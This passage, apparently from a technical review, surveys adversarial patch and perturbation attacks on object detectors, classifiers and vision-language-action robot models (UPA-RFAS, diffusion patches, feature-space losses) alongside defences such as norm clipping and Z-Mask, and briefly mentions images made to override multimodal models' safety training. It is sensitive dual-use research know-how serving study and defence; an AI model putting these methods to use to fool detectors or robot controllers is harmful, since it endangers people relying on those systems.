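The second and third rows are the closest match, since both methods estimate a gradient from random trials and differ mainly in whether they adjust latents or pixels. Adjusting latents did better by 30 points or more on every detector. The comparison isn't exact, because the latent method had eight settings to choose from and the pixel version had four, and scores on DETR ranged from 57.3 to 77.7 depending on the setting. The fourth row shows that pixel search without gradients can also do much better if it changes whole squares at a time instead of adjusting every value slightly.

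With true gradients, the order reverses on four of the five detectors. The pixel method there comes from Thys and colleagues, who published it in 2019, and the latent method from Hu and colleagues, who searched a pretrained GAN in 2021. The main benefit of a small latent space in this experiment is that it makes up for missing gradients. (Neither method with gradients did much to DETR, perhaps because *Patch of Invisibility* kept their default settings.)

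The loss also pushed each patch to resemble a chosen class, and the method clipped the latent values to keep the pictures natural. In a survey, 40 people rated the naturalness of three patches from each method. The averages were 72% for the new patches, 60% for those of Hu and colleagues and 15% for the pixel patches of Thys and colleagues. Ratings of the three Hu patches ranged from 25% to 100%, so the ranking of the top two methods could depend on which patches people saw. All the tests were digital, and *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) still lists the method as having no physical test.

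### Patches from diffusion models

GAN images can look odd, and a GAN may have lost variety through collapse before the patch-maker ever uses it. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, turned to diffusion models for these reasons. They began with a picture that a modified Stable Diffusion generates from a text description. Each optimisation step then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the patch's latents $u$, up to the halfway level of the diffusion process.
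2. Remove the noise in three rounds, guided by the same text.
3. Paste the resulting patch onto the people in a batch of photographs and run the detector.
4. Pass the gradient back through the denoising and update $u$.

In symbols, the patch that the detector receives is

$$p = S\big(\sqrt{a}\,u + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon,\; c\big),$$

where $S$ is the denoising (including the conversion to pixels), $c$ the text, $\epsilon$ the noise and $a$ a number that sets how much of the original survives. The weights stay fixed, so this is another search over latents. The difference from a GAN search is that every step pulls the patch back towards the description. Lin and colleagues found the text crucial for keeping the patch natural during the search.

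This adds computation to each step of an already slow task. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports that optimising one detector patch took about 3.5 hours on an RTX 4090, a fast graphics card.

### Does realism still cost attack strength?

Lin and colleagues described their patches' attack performance only as "acceptable". Two later benchmarks include their method, the pixel patch of Thys and colleagues, and the GAN patch of Hu and colleagues, but their rankings are opposite.

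*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks under uniform conditions on photographs of people. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on animated pedestrians in three-dimensional driving scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The last row of the table averages its results over 15 detectors other than the one used to make the patches.

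| Test | Pixels (Thys) | GAN latents (Hu) | Diffusion latents (Lin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng: average precision for "person" (lower is stronger) | 33.9 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| Wang: success rate with access to the detector, % (higher is stronger) | 23.5 | 19.4 | 37.8 |
| Wang: success rate on other detectors, % (higher is stronger) | 28.3 | 34.8 | 38.0 |

In the photographs, the pixel patch left the detectors with less than half the score that either natural-looking patch did, so realism made the attack much weaker. Diffusion was barely better than the GAN. In the driving scenes, the diffusion patch beat the pixel patch in both tests, possibly because pedestrians there turn, walk behind objects and pass through changing light. A pixel patch optimised for flat photographs may depend on fine patterns that these changes destroy, while a large natural shape survives them. That would also fit the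 last row, where both generator methods transferred better than the pixel patch, as they did for faces. However, the two studies use different measures and detectors, and neither tested this explanation.

Beating a pixel patch from 2019 doesn't show that a patch can look natural without losing strength. The strongest attack in the driving scenes was MotionPatch itself, with an average success rate of 72.9%. It adjusts the pixels of a clothing texture and has no term that favours natural pictures, though it had the advantage of training in scenes like those in the test. Its scores on two of the detectors are identical in the tables for direct attack and for transfer, so some of these figures may be wrong. A second diffusion method, BadPatch, reached 28.1%, only slightly more than the 2019 patch. The comparison didn't include a natural-looking patch trained in the same way as MotionPatch, so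 it doesn't show how much strength a patch loses from realism alone.

*Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues) re-examined existing natural-looking patches and found a "pervasive imbalance" between appearance and attack strength. It attributes this to the smaller search space that results from requiring patches to look natural, and proposes optimising the diffusion model's class input as a remedy. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), which trains a GAN to make patches against image classifiers, also describes a trade-off as typical of realistic methods. The smaller search space is a good explanation when the optimiser has accurate gradients and the patch is used against the network it was made for. It matters less without gradients or on an unfamiliar network, where a larger space mostly adds ways for the attack to fail.

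A natural look might still be useful if it helped a patch get past defences. Zheng and colleagues tested six defences that find and remove patches or correct for them. The defences raised the detectors' scores much less for natural-looking patches, but those patches had also lowered the scores less to begin with. With five of the six defences, the detectors still scored lower against the pixel patch than against the diffusion patch. With NAPGuard, which was designed partly for natural-looking patches, the two scores were level at about 74.

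Natural-looking patches may not keep their remaining advantage in escaping detection. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between these patches and the other kind, although many people had assumed that natural-looking patches escape detection because they contain less of it. They concluded that the defences had mostly been trained on other sorts of patch. When they retrained NAPGuard on a wider collection, its score under the diffusion attack rose from 71.4 to 85.7, slightly above the 85.1 it reached under the pixel attack.

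## Patches optimised against the internal features of robot-control models

The detector studies did not establish whether a loss on internal features would make a patch transfer better. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence with UPA-RFAS, an attack on robot-control models published in November 2025. It adjusts the pixels of one patch, mainly to disturb a surrogate model's internal features, and they compare it with pixel patches optimised against the surrogate's actions. An ordinary classifier shows more clearly why a patch covering 5% of an image can affect a network's later layers so strongly.

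### How a small patch outweighs the rest of an image

ResNet50 computes class scores from the average of the 49 feature vectors in its last grid. Each position has equal weight, but longer vectors shift the average more.

Suppose a banana fills the picture, and every vector has a length, or norm, of one and points in a direction $b$ that the last layer scores as "banana". A patch then replaces three of the vectors with vectors of length 20 that point in an unrelated direction $t$, which the last layer scores as "toaster". The average becomes

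$$\frac{46\,b + 3\times 20\,t}{49} \approx 0.94\,b + 1.22\,t.$$

If the last layer weights both directions equally, the label changes to "toaster", although 46 of the 49 positions still contain banana features. Any length above about 15 would be enough to change the label.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found unusually long vectors at the patch's location in real networks. Their explanation starts from the fact that a pixel mostly influences nearby positions in the grid, and that its influence falls off with distance roughly like a bell curve. A small patch can therefore make large changes at only a few positions. Let $\tilde f_i$ be the clean image's vector at position $i$, and $f^*_i$ the change that the patch causes there. Under idealised assumptions, the patch can succeed only if

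$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i \|f^*_i\| \;>\; \sum_i \|\tilde f_i\|.$$

If the change is spread evenly over $k$ of the 49 positions, each change must exceed $49/(\sqrt{2}\,k)$ times the average clean length. That is about 11.5 times for three positions and 2.2 times for 16. Yu and colleagues estimated a minimum of 2.2 for patches covering 5% of the image, so real patches spread their effect more widely than the three-vector example does. The largest change exceeded this minimum in 99.2% of the images they tested, even though the derivation assumes that features align with the class weights more closely than they generally do.

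The effect grows with depth. At the ends of ResNet50's four groups of layers, the change at the patch averaged 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 times the typical clean length. In 2019, *DoPa*, a paper on detecting attacks, had already described meaningless patterns whose activations overwhelm those of real objects. Later work calls this over-activation.

### Defences that act on large activations

Yu and colleagues' defence caps the length of each vector at a multiple $\alpha$ of the average length in its layer:

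$$g_i = \frac{f_i}{\|f_i\|}\,\min\big(\|f_i\|,\; \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big).$$

In the banana example, the average length with the patch present is 106/49, or about 2.16. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the cap shortens the three "toaster" vectors from 20 to 2.38. They then contribute about 7 to the sum, compared with 46 for "banana", so the original label returns. Yu and colleagues apply the cap after every block of layers so that the effect can't build up.

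They tested it against adaptive patches, which the attacker optimises with the defence already in place. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

| Defence | No patch | Patch made with the 2017 method | LaVAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Smoothing areas with sharp pixel changes | 69.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| PatchGuard | 67.0 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Norm clipping, $\alpha = 1.1$ | 73.3 | 59.6 | 59.5 |

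The smoothing defence relies on a patch having sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. An adaptive patch can work without these changes, so the defence fails almost completely against it. It is harder for a patch to work without feature vectors of large magnitude, because it needs them to outweigh the rest of the image.

*PatchGuard* (2020) relies on a similar argument for networks whose features each depend on only a small part of the image. A patch must create a small region of abnormally high feature values to change the label, and the defence finds this region with a sliding window and masks it. ResNet50's features depend on much larger parts of the image, which helps explain PatchGuard's lower scores here.

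Results with a different patch shape fit Yu and colleagues' explanation. A patch four times as wide as it is high affects more positions, so it needs less extreme vectors, and it lowered the defended network's accuracy from 58.3% to 55.4% (with $\alpha = 1.0$). Patches optimised for a single image lowered it to 50.6%. The defence can also fail when the real object has little texture, perhaps because the object's feature vectors are short.

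*Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) presents Z-Mask, a defence that finds the patch and covers it. Z-Mask expresses each activation as a number of standard deviations from its average on clean images, then looks for connected regions with extreme values. Deeper layers are better at telling the patch from harmless regions, but early layers locate it more precisely, so Z-Mask keeps the early-layer regions that the deeper layers also flag.

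BiseNet, a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene, scored 0.687 out of 1 without a patch. A large adversarial patch lowered the score to 0.220, and the Z-Mask defence raised it to 0.621. A random patch of the same size, with no defence, gave 0.653, so Z-Mask removed most of the adversarial effect. In a random pair of photographs, one with a printed patch and one without, Z-Mask would give the patched one the higher detection score almost 99% of the time.

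Rossolini and colleagues then optimised patches to both attack the network and evade Z-Mask, trying different balances between the two aims. None of these patches did more damage than the ordinary ones, and those that escaped detection had almost no effect on the network. This is good evidence that the patches depend on over-activation, although a better search might find an exception. An attacker could also use several patches at once. *SpaNN* (2025) finds that earlier defences largely neglected this case, and looks for multiple patches in the first layer's activations.

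### Patches for robot-control models

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and returns a movement for a robot. In OpenVLA, a widely used example, a vision encoder converts the image into feature vectors called visual tokens. A projector adapts these to the format of a language model, which processes them with the instruction. The last stage returns the numbers, typically seven, that control the arm.

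ResNet50 averages its features, but OpenVLA's language model combines them using attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. A patch could dominate by receiving large attention weights, so the calculation for 49 averaged vectors doesn't apply directly.

Earlier patches against OpenVLA used output losses. One of them, called UADA, pushes the predicted movement as far as possible from the correct one. As Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out, these attacks require gradients from the whole model and are designed around OpenVLA or a particular arm. A month before UPA-RFAS, they proposed a patch that needs access only to the encoders. Its loss rewards changes in the visual tokens and in their similarity to the words of the instruction. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA's vision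 encoder to produce the same features with and without a patch, which made it more resistant to their own patches and to some earlier ones. (*ADVLA* (2025) also attacks the projected features, but with faint changes to parts of the image instead of a visible patch.)

### The feature losses in UPA-RFAS

UPA-RFAS works on features taken after the projector. If $z$ is the surrogate's features for a clean image and $\tilde z$ its features for the same image with the patch, the deviation loss is

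$$L_1 = \|\tilde z - z\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute changes. The attack maximises it. Lu and colleagues justify this by assuming that the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, given by a matrix $A$ plus a remainder. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the surrogate and $\Delta g$ the change in the target, then

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon,$$

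where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the remainder can change. If the surrogate's features move by 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, a factor of 0.5 guarantees that the target's features move by at least 3. With a factor of 0.1, the formula guarantees nothing.

In the reported measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features, and the most strongly shared directions matched almost perfectly. This supports the general idea but doesn't establish the guarantee, because $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the worst-matched direction. Changing the target's features also doesn't necessarily make the robot fail.

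The contrastive loss concerns the direction of the features. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$, it is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, \tilde z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(z_i, \tilde z_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is 0.07. Researchers usually minimise this loss to make two views of the same scene match. UPA-RFAS maximises it, so that a patched image's features no longer match those of the clean image it came from. Take a batch of two, the size that Lu and colleagues used. If a clean image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.5 to the other patched image, the loss is about 0.003. If the patch changes these similarities to 0.4 and 0.6, it rises to about 2.9. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the patch can't raise this loss merely by making the features larger.

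### Inner and outer optimisation

Other researchers had found that attacks often transfer better when the surrogate has been adversarially trained. Training a large robot-control model this way would be very expensive, so UPA-RFAS imitates the effect in two alternating stages:

1. With the patch fixed, the inner stage takes eight steps to find a faint change to each image, at most 2 levels out of 255 per pixel, that reduces the patch's effect on the features.
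2. With those faint changes fixed, the outer stage takes 50 steps to adjust the patch so that it disturbs the features anyway. It draws new positions, rotations and skews along the way.

The attacker uses the faint changes only to make the optimisation harder and doesn't need them once the patch is finished. Lu and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations. If each includes both stages, making one patch takes 116,000 gradient steps, most of them through a model with seven billion parameters.

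The outer stage adds two more losses. The attention loss selects the 30% of instruction tokens with the strongest attention to the clean image. It favours patches that increase these tokens' attention to the patch's area and penalises increases elsewhere. The semantic loss averages the features in the patch's area and moves them towards phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and away from the current instruction. All the losses act on the surrogate's internal features, and none uses its predicted movement.

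### Transfer to other robot-control models

The patch measured 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. Lu and colleagues tested it in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of tasks, and made 100 attempts per suite. They optimised one patch on an OpenVLA model fine-tuned in simulation and another on an OpenVLA model trained with recordings of real robots. (They call the second setting "physical", but the target models still ran in the simulator.)

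The targets were two versions of OpenVLA-oft, which is built on OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, and π0, a model with a different architecture and training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Target | Surrogate's data | No patch | Strongest output-loss patch | UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all suites | Simulated | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 |
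| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all suites | Real | 98.25 | 65.00 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-oft, one model per suite | Simulated | 97.00 | 60.75 | 43.50 |
| OpenVLA-oft, one model per suite | Real | 97.00 | 84.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | Simulated | 92.00 | 88.50 | 86.00 |
| π0 | Real | 92.00 | 89.00 | 83.50 |

On OpenVLA itself, one version of UADA did slightly better, reducing success to zero in both settings, compared with 0.5% and 2.75% for UPA-RFAS. The output loss therefore worked at least as well against a model close to the surrogate, while the feature losses worked much better on OpenVLA-oft. We would expect this if output-loss patches exploit details of one model's final stages.

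Shared training data also affects how well the patches work. The simulated surrogate was trained on LIBERO's suite of long tasks. On the OpenVLA-oft model for that suite, UPA-RFAS and several output-loss patches all reduced task success to 3% or 4%. On the other three suites, task success averaged 57% with UPA-RFAS and at least 80% with each output-loss patch.

Transfer to π0 was weak. Each average covers 400 attempts, so the 2.5-point lead over the strongest alternative in the simulated setting is only about one standard error. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 71.7%, so some of the drop on π0 may also come from having any patch in view.

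### Which losses matter

Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured transfer from the surrogate trained on real data to the per-suite OpenVLA-oft models.

| Version | Tasks completed, % |
|---|---|
| Full method | 61.50 |
| Without the inner stage | 62.25 |
| Without the attention loss | 62.50 |
| Without the semantic loss | 63.50 |
| Without the deviation loss | 64.00 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 70.75 |
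| Without either feature loss | 85.75 |

The standard error of a difference between two rows is about 3.4 points, so only the last two rows clearly differ from the full method. Most of the transfer comes from the two feature losses, especially the contrastive one. The more elaborate additions may help, but this experiment can't confirm that they do.

How well the semantic loss works also depends heavily on its phrases. The robots completed 71.25% of tasks when the loss used only action words such as "open", and 75% when it used only direction words. Both attacks were weaker than the attack without the semantic loss.

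Enlarging the patch strengthened the attack far more than any of the extra losses did. As the patch's area rose from 3% to 5%, 7% and 10% of the image, average success fell from 79.75% to 61.5%, 39% and 20.75%. The results for individual suites were less regular. On the spatial suite, success rose from 28% to 41% when the patch grew from 7% to 10%, which suggests that separate optimisation runs can differ a lot.

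Lu and colleagues also ran a small test in which a physical robot tried three tasks three times each with the patch in view. They put the patch in several positions, and all nine attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the robot's true success rate could still be as high as 28%. A comparison with a harmless printed pattern would have helped to show how much of the effect came from the attack.

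### What the patches show about the models

The UADA patches look like robot grippers. Lu and colleagues consider this a sign of overfitting to the robot's appearance, and say their own patch does not imitate the robot. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) examined the vision encoder's features and reached a different conclusion in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

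They measured how closely each visual token resembled the tokens that normally cover the robot. UADA's patch produced strongly robot-like features at its location, as if a second robot had entered the scene. They reported similar effects for UPA-RFAS. The two accounts are compatible if the patch doesn't look like a robot to a person but still produces robot-like features in the encoder. That would be another example of the hidden patterns that make synthetic patches hard to interpret.

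The defence relies on the robot's joint sensors, which a patch can't change. It uses the joint positions and the camera's known location to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then checks whether the robot-like features are there. Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, one that preserves the real robot's features and one that minimises the mismatch. Both weakened the patch, so disturbing the model's perception of the robot seems important to how these patches work.

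### Why changes to activations do not transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that may seem to contradict UPA-RFAS. They trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only their random starting values, then optimised universal perturbations on some networks and tested them on the others. Perturbations added to the input images transferred well. Those added directly to a layer's activations worked on the original networks but rarely transferred, except occasionally at the first layer tested.

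A simple model explains the difference. Suppose one network computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its features and $w$ its final weights. A second network has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two networks give the same output for every image but represent the image differently.

Adding a change $\delta$ directly to the features changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. For example, if $w = \delta = (1, 0)$ and $Q$ swaps the two coordinates, the first output changes by 1 and the second doesn't change. If $Q$ were instead a random rotation of 512 features, the second output would change on average by only about 3.5% as much as the first, and in a random direction.

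Now put a patch in the image instead. If it changes the first network's features by $\Delta z$, the second network computes its own version of the change, $Q^{-1}\Delta z$. Its output changes by

$$(Q^\top w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\Delta z) = w \cdot \Delta z,$$

exactly as much as the first network's. The attacker never has to translate between the two sets of features, because each network computes its own from the pixels.

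UPA-RFAS works in this second way, because it produces an image even though it measures its loss on internal features. Transfer between real networks is imperfect because they don't compute identical functions, but the experiment on direct changes to activations doesn't rule out transfer.

A second finding by Gupta and colleagues is harder to reconcile with UPA-RFAS. They argue that images given to models with a separate vision encoder and projector act much like direct changes to the language model's activations, because each projector represents images differently. This could explain why images designed to override one model's safety training usually fail on others. OpenVLA has the same kind of structure, so one might expect patches optimised against it to transfer badly too.

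Transfer may depend on how closely the models are related. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on different data, and direct changes to activations transferred between the resulting versions. The internal features of these versions had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Likewise, UPA-RFAS transferred well to OpenVLA-oft, which is built on OpenVLA, and poorly to the independently developed π0. The robot attack also has an easier goal, since almost any wrong movement can ruin a task, whereas overriding safety training requires a particular kind of answer.

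### Features that several classifiers share

*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes the Robust Feature Coverage Attack, which uses a different method to make attacks transfer between models. It searches for features that survive noise and that several classifiers recognise, then blends them into a photograph. Like UPA-RFAS, it optimises each attack directly instead of training a generator to produce many.

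It uses a pretrained autoencoder, a network whose encoder $E$ converts an image into features and whose decoder $D$ converts them back. The first stage encodes images of the target class and adjusts the features until three classifiers recognise the decoded image even with added noise. The second stage weakens the features that matter most for the photograph's original label and adds the new ones:

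$$x' = m \odot D\big(\alpha \odot f_t + (1 - S) \odot E(x)\big) + (1 - m) \odot x.$$

Here $f_t$ denotes the target-class features, $\alpha$ sets their strength at each point, and $S$ is high where the original features matter most. The mask $m$ determines which parts of the photograph $x$ change. The optimiser adjusts $\alpha$ and $m$ together, with penalties that keep the mask small and the result close to the original. The method resembles latent perturbation more than a feature-space attack, because the loss comes from the three classifiers' outputs and the adjusted features belong to the autoencoder rather than a target network.

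In the digital test, the attack produced the chosen label on ResNet101 for 59% of images, and on the larger of two wide ResNets for 43%. Neither network was among the three used in the optimisation. Wang and colleagues also printed 100 of the images and photographed them from 10 centimetres away. On networks outside the optimisation, these succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 19% for the next-best method and 14% for copy/paste attacks. At an angle of 45 degrees, success fell to 22%. (Their tables also list a method called RFLA, but this is a reflected-light attack unrelated to RFLA-Perturb and RFLA-Gen.)

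The printed test is easier in one respect than placing a patch in a scene, because the print contained the whole altered photograph, including the background used in the optimisation. The altered area might not work if an attacker cut it out and placed it beside another object.

The attack also had some success on two models that answer questions about images. The target class appeared in 44% of MiniGPT-4's image descriptions and 41% of LLaVA's. Adding the target's name or related words to the prompt raised these figures to 65% and 57%, but such a prompt makes the word more likely to appear in the answer whatever the image contains.

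## Generators trained on internal-feature losses for whole-image perturbations

UPA-RFAS uses feature losses to optimise a single patch. Such losses can also train a generator, but researchers who do this mostly produce whole-image perturbations, which are faint changes usually limited to 10 or 16 levels per pixel on the scale of 0 to 255. Results for these perturbations are only indirect evidence about patches, which cover a small area and can change it completely. They are still useful because the methods combine a trained generator with a feature-space loss, and because researchers have compared these methods more systematically than patch methods.

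### A generator trained on mid-level features

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator that takes a photograph and returns an altered version of it. A training step works as follows:

1. The generator computes an altered photograph, with no limit on the changes.
2. The code clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ levels of its original value.
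3. A fixed classifier, the surrogate, computes features for the original and the clipped photograph, up to a chosen middle layer.
4. The optimiser changes the generator's weights to increase the distance between the two sets of features.

If $h_l(x)$ stands for the surrogate's features at layer $l$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \big\|h_l(x) - h_l(\hat x)\big\|^2, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(G_\theta(x)\big).$$

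The loss needs no labels and no target class.

Nakka and Salzmann chose the layer for the loss by trying about five blocks of layers in each surrogate. In ResNet152, they picked the end of the third of its four layer groups. The best layer for a surrogate did not depend on the target network, so an attacker has to search only once per surrogate.

They explain the choice of middle layers by what the filters at each depth respond to. Disrupting the early filters takes larger pixel changes than the limit allows. Late filters respond to whole objects and depend more on the particular network and its task. Middle filters respond to textures, and images synthesised to activate them look similar across several architectures. The filters that the attack disrupted most in VGG16 and SqueezeNet also showed similar patterns, and the perturbations repeated those patterns.

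Visual similarity between selected filters is fairly weak evidence. The transfer results are stronger, because Nakka and Salzmann used the same generator architectures as two earlier methods, GAP and CDA, whose losses use the classifier's output. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed, averaged over five surrogates and, for each, the four networks it wasn't. (The published averages for comics and X-rays include the surrogate, so these are recalculated without it.)

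| Images used to train the generator | GAP | CDA | Mid-level feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.5 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Comics | 71.3 | 75.8 | 88.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.7 |

With ImageNet training images, all three methods changed the surrogate's label for at least 96% of images, so the losses differ clearly only on other networks. The generator doesn't need to train on photographs like those it will attack, since training on comics worked as well. Training on X-rays worked much less well, but it gave the feature loss its largest advantage.

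The perturbations also transferred from classification to object detection. Averaged over four versions of the SSD detector, mean average precision was 62.7 on clean images. Generators trained against ordinary classifiers with the feature loss lowered it to 9.3, compared with 14.4 for CDA. The attack was less effective against adversarially trained classifiers. On one of them, the feature loss added only 3.3 percentage points to the error rate, less than either older method did.

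### A large distance can come from a few features

*NAT* (2025) found that a generator trained with this loss strongly affected a few neurons that represent similar concepts and left most of the layer's other neurons unaffected. A large feature distance can therefore come from changes to only a few neurons.

The squared distance may encourage this. If $d_j$ is the change in feature $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_j} \sum_k d_k^2 = 2d_j,$$

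so a feature that has already moved by 10 gets ten times as strong a push as one that has moved by 1. A sum of absolute changes, like the deviation loss in UPA-RFAS, pushes equally on both. *NAT* takes another approach and trains generators to disrupt individual neurons.

### Refining one image at a time

A feature loss doesn't require a generator. The Intermediate Level Attack, from *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, optimises each image separately. It starts from an adversarial example $x'$ that another attack has made from an image $x$, and looks for a new version $x''$ that changes the features further in the same direction:

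$$\max_{x''} \; \big(h_l(x'') - h_l(x)\big) \cdot \big(h_l(x') - h_l(x)\big), \qquad \|x'' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Suppose the first attack changed two features by (1, 0), and two candidates change them by (3, 0) and (0, 5). Nakka and Salzmann's loss would score (0, 5) higher, because its squared distance is 25 rather than 9. The Intermediate Level Attack's objective scores (3, 0) higher, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 3 rather than 0. A more flexible version of this objective has separate terms for the size and direction of the change, but it needs more tuning.

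Attacks target an inner layer because the allowed pixel change is limited. A stronger perturbation usually transfers better, but in pixel space it is also easier to see. The change at an inner layer can grow without a larger change to the pixels.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 as the surrogate. Twenty steps of MI-FGSM, a common attack that follows the output loss with momentum, left DenseNet121 with 35.1% accuracy and GoogLeNet with 45.1%. Ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten of the Intermediate Level Attack lowered these figures to 30.4% and 37.7%. Both runs took twenty steps, so the gain didn't come from a longer search.

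The attack includes a method for choosing the layer using only the surrogate. The user runs the attack at each layer, measures how much it enlarges the change throughout the network, and picks the latest layer where the enlargement still peaks. With ResNet18 and MI-FGSM, this method selected the best layer for all three target networks. Moving to later layers helps at first because the starting direction there is closer to one that fools many networks. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate's decision boundary is almost straight, and pushing directly across it exploits the surrogate specifically.

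### A common benchmark

Papers on these attacks use different images, perturbation limits and target networks, which makes their results hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a perturbation limit of 16 levels. Image-by-image attacks usually ran for ten steps on a ResNet50 surrogate. The tests covered four convolutional networks (including ResNet50), four vision transformers and five defences.

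Their results allow a rough comparison of losses for both kinds of construction. The table shows the average success rate within each group of targets, excluding ResNet50.

| Attack | Construction | Loss | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Each image separately | Output | 50 | 23 | 32 |
| P2FA | Each image separately | Features | 93 | 69 | 49 |
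| CDA | Generator | Output | 98 | 61 | 54 |
| Nakka and Salzmann | Generator | Features | 99 | 79 | 53 |

The feature loss made almost no difference between the two generators on convolutional networks or defences, but it raised success on transformers by 18 points. This suggests that mid-level features help most when the target is built differently from the surrogate. P2FA's lead over MI-FGSM is larger, but the two differ in more than the loss. P2FA estimates which features matter most, perturbs them repeatedly, and then looks for pixels that produce the altered features. BFA, which also weights features by importance, had the highest average success of the feature-based attacks that work image by image. It averaged about 71% across targets that included ResNet50 and the defences, compared with 69.3% for P2FA and 38.3% for MI-FGSM.

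Comparing generators with attacks that work on one image at a time is less fair, and Wang and colleagues warn against comparing across these categories. A generator learns from many images before the test, while the other attacks start from scratch on each image. The surrogates may also differ. The table of generator results doesn't name a surrogate, but two of the generators fooled ResNet50 in only 68% of cases and VGG16 in about 90%, which would be odd if ResNet50 had been their surrogate. One of the two comes from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), which trains its generator on internal attention features from two transformers. Its average fooling rate was 58.5%, well below the 75.1% for Nakka and Salzmann's generator, although the paper reports better transfer than earlier methods.

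Other methods also improve transfer, and some may work better than a feature loss. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step raised MI-FGSM's average from 38.3% to 49.6%. OPS, which computes gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies, had the highest average among the attacks on separate images, at 91.2%. Patch training already averages over transformations, so it may provide some of the benefit that a feature loss brings to a basic whole-image attack.

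### Reaching a chosen label

The results above count any wrong label as a success. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that must produce a particular label, and the feature losses did much worse on these. BFA produced the chosen label in only 4.3% of cases on average and 24.8% on ResNet50 itself.

They conclude that changing intermediate features "consistently outperforms" changing the final scores in targeted attacks, but in their results only one of the three methods they class as feature-based did clearly better. That method, which mixes features from clean images into those of the adversarial image during optimisation, averaged 37.7%. The other two averaged 11.6% and 13.3%, below the 14.5% and 14.8% averaged by the two methods that act on final scores.

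M3D, the best targeted generator in the benchmark, averaged 46.8%. It combines a classification loss with a term that reduces disagreement between two surrogates. An output loss can therefore transfer well if training discourages overfitting to one network.

*Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021) trains a generator with an output loss against one classifier, then feeds the perturbations to three other classifiers without the photographs, scaled up to normal brightness. The classifiers' mean confidence in the target class ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations optimised on single images. This suggests that the generator had learned a pattern that several networks classify as the target class by itself. A universal patch needs this property too, since it can't depend on the photograph around it.

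### Preserving objects inside the generator

The feature losses described so far use the surrogate's features. Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, examined the generator's own features instead. The generators they studied shrink the photograph, pass it through six blocks that add most of the perturbation, and enlarge it again. The object's outline is still clear in the first two blocks but becomes blurred in the later ones.

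To measure this, they split each block's features into two clusters and compared the result with the true outline of the object. In a generator called BIA, the overlap fell from 36% in the first two blocks to 30% in the last two. Generators whose overlap varied less between blocks tended to transfer better, but the comparison covered only six methods, and BIA was an exception. Its overlap varied slightly more than CDA's, yet it transferred much better to unfamiliar types of image.

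Jeong and colleagues then tried to keep the outline intact. They trained a second generator, the teacher, whose weights $\theta'$ are a slow-moving average of the first generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta.$$

The averaging smooths out short-lived noise. An extra loss then compares the two generators' features, $g$ and $g'$, in the first two blocks:

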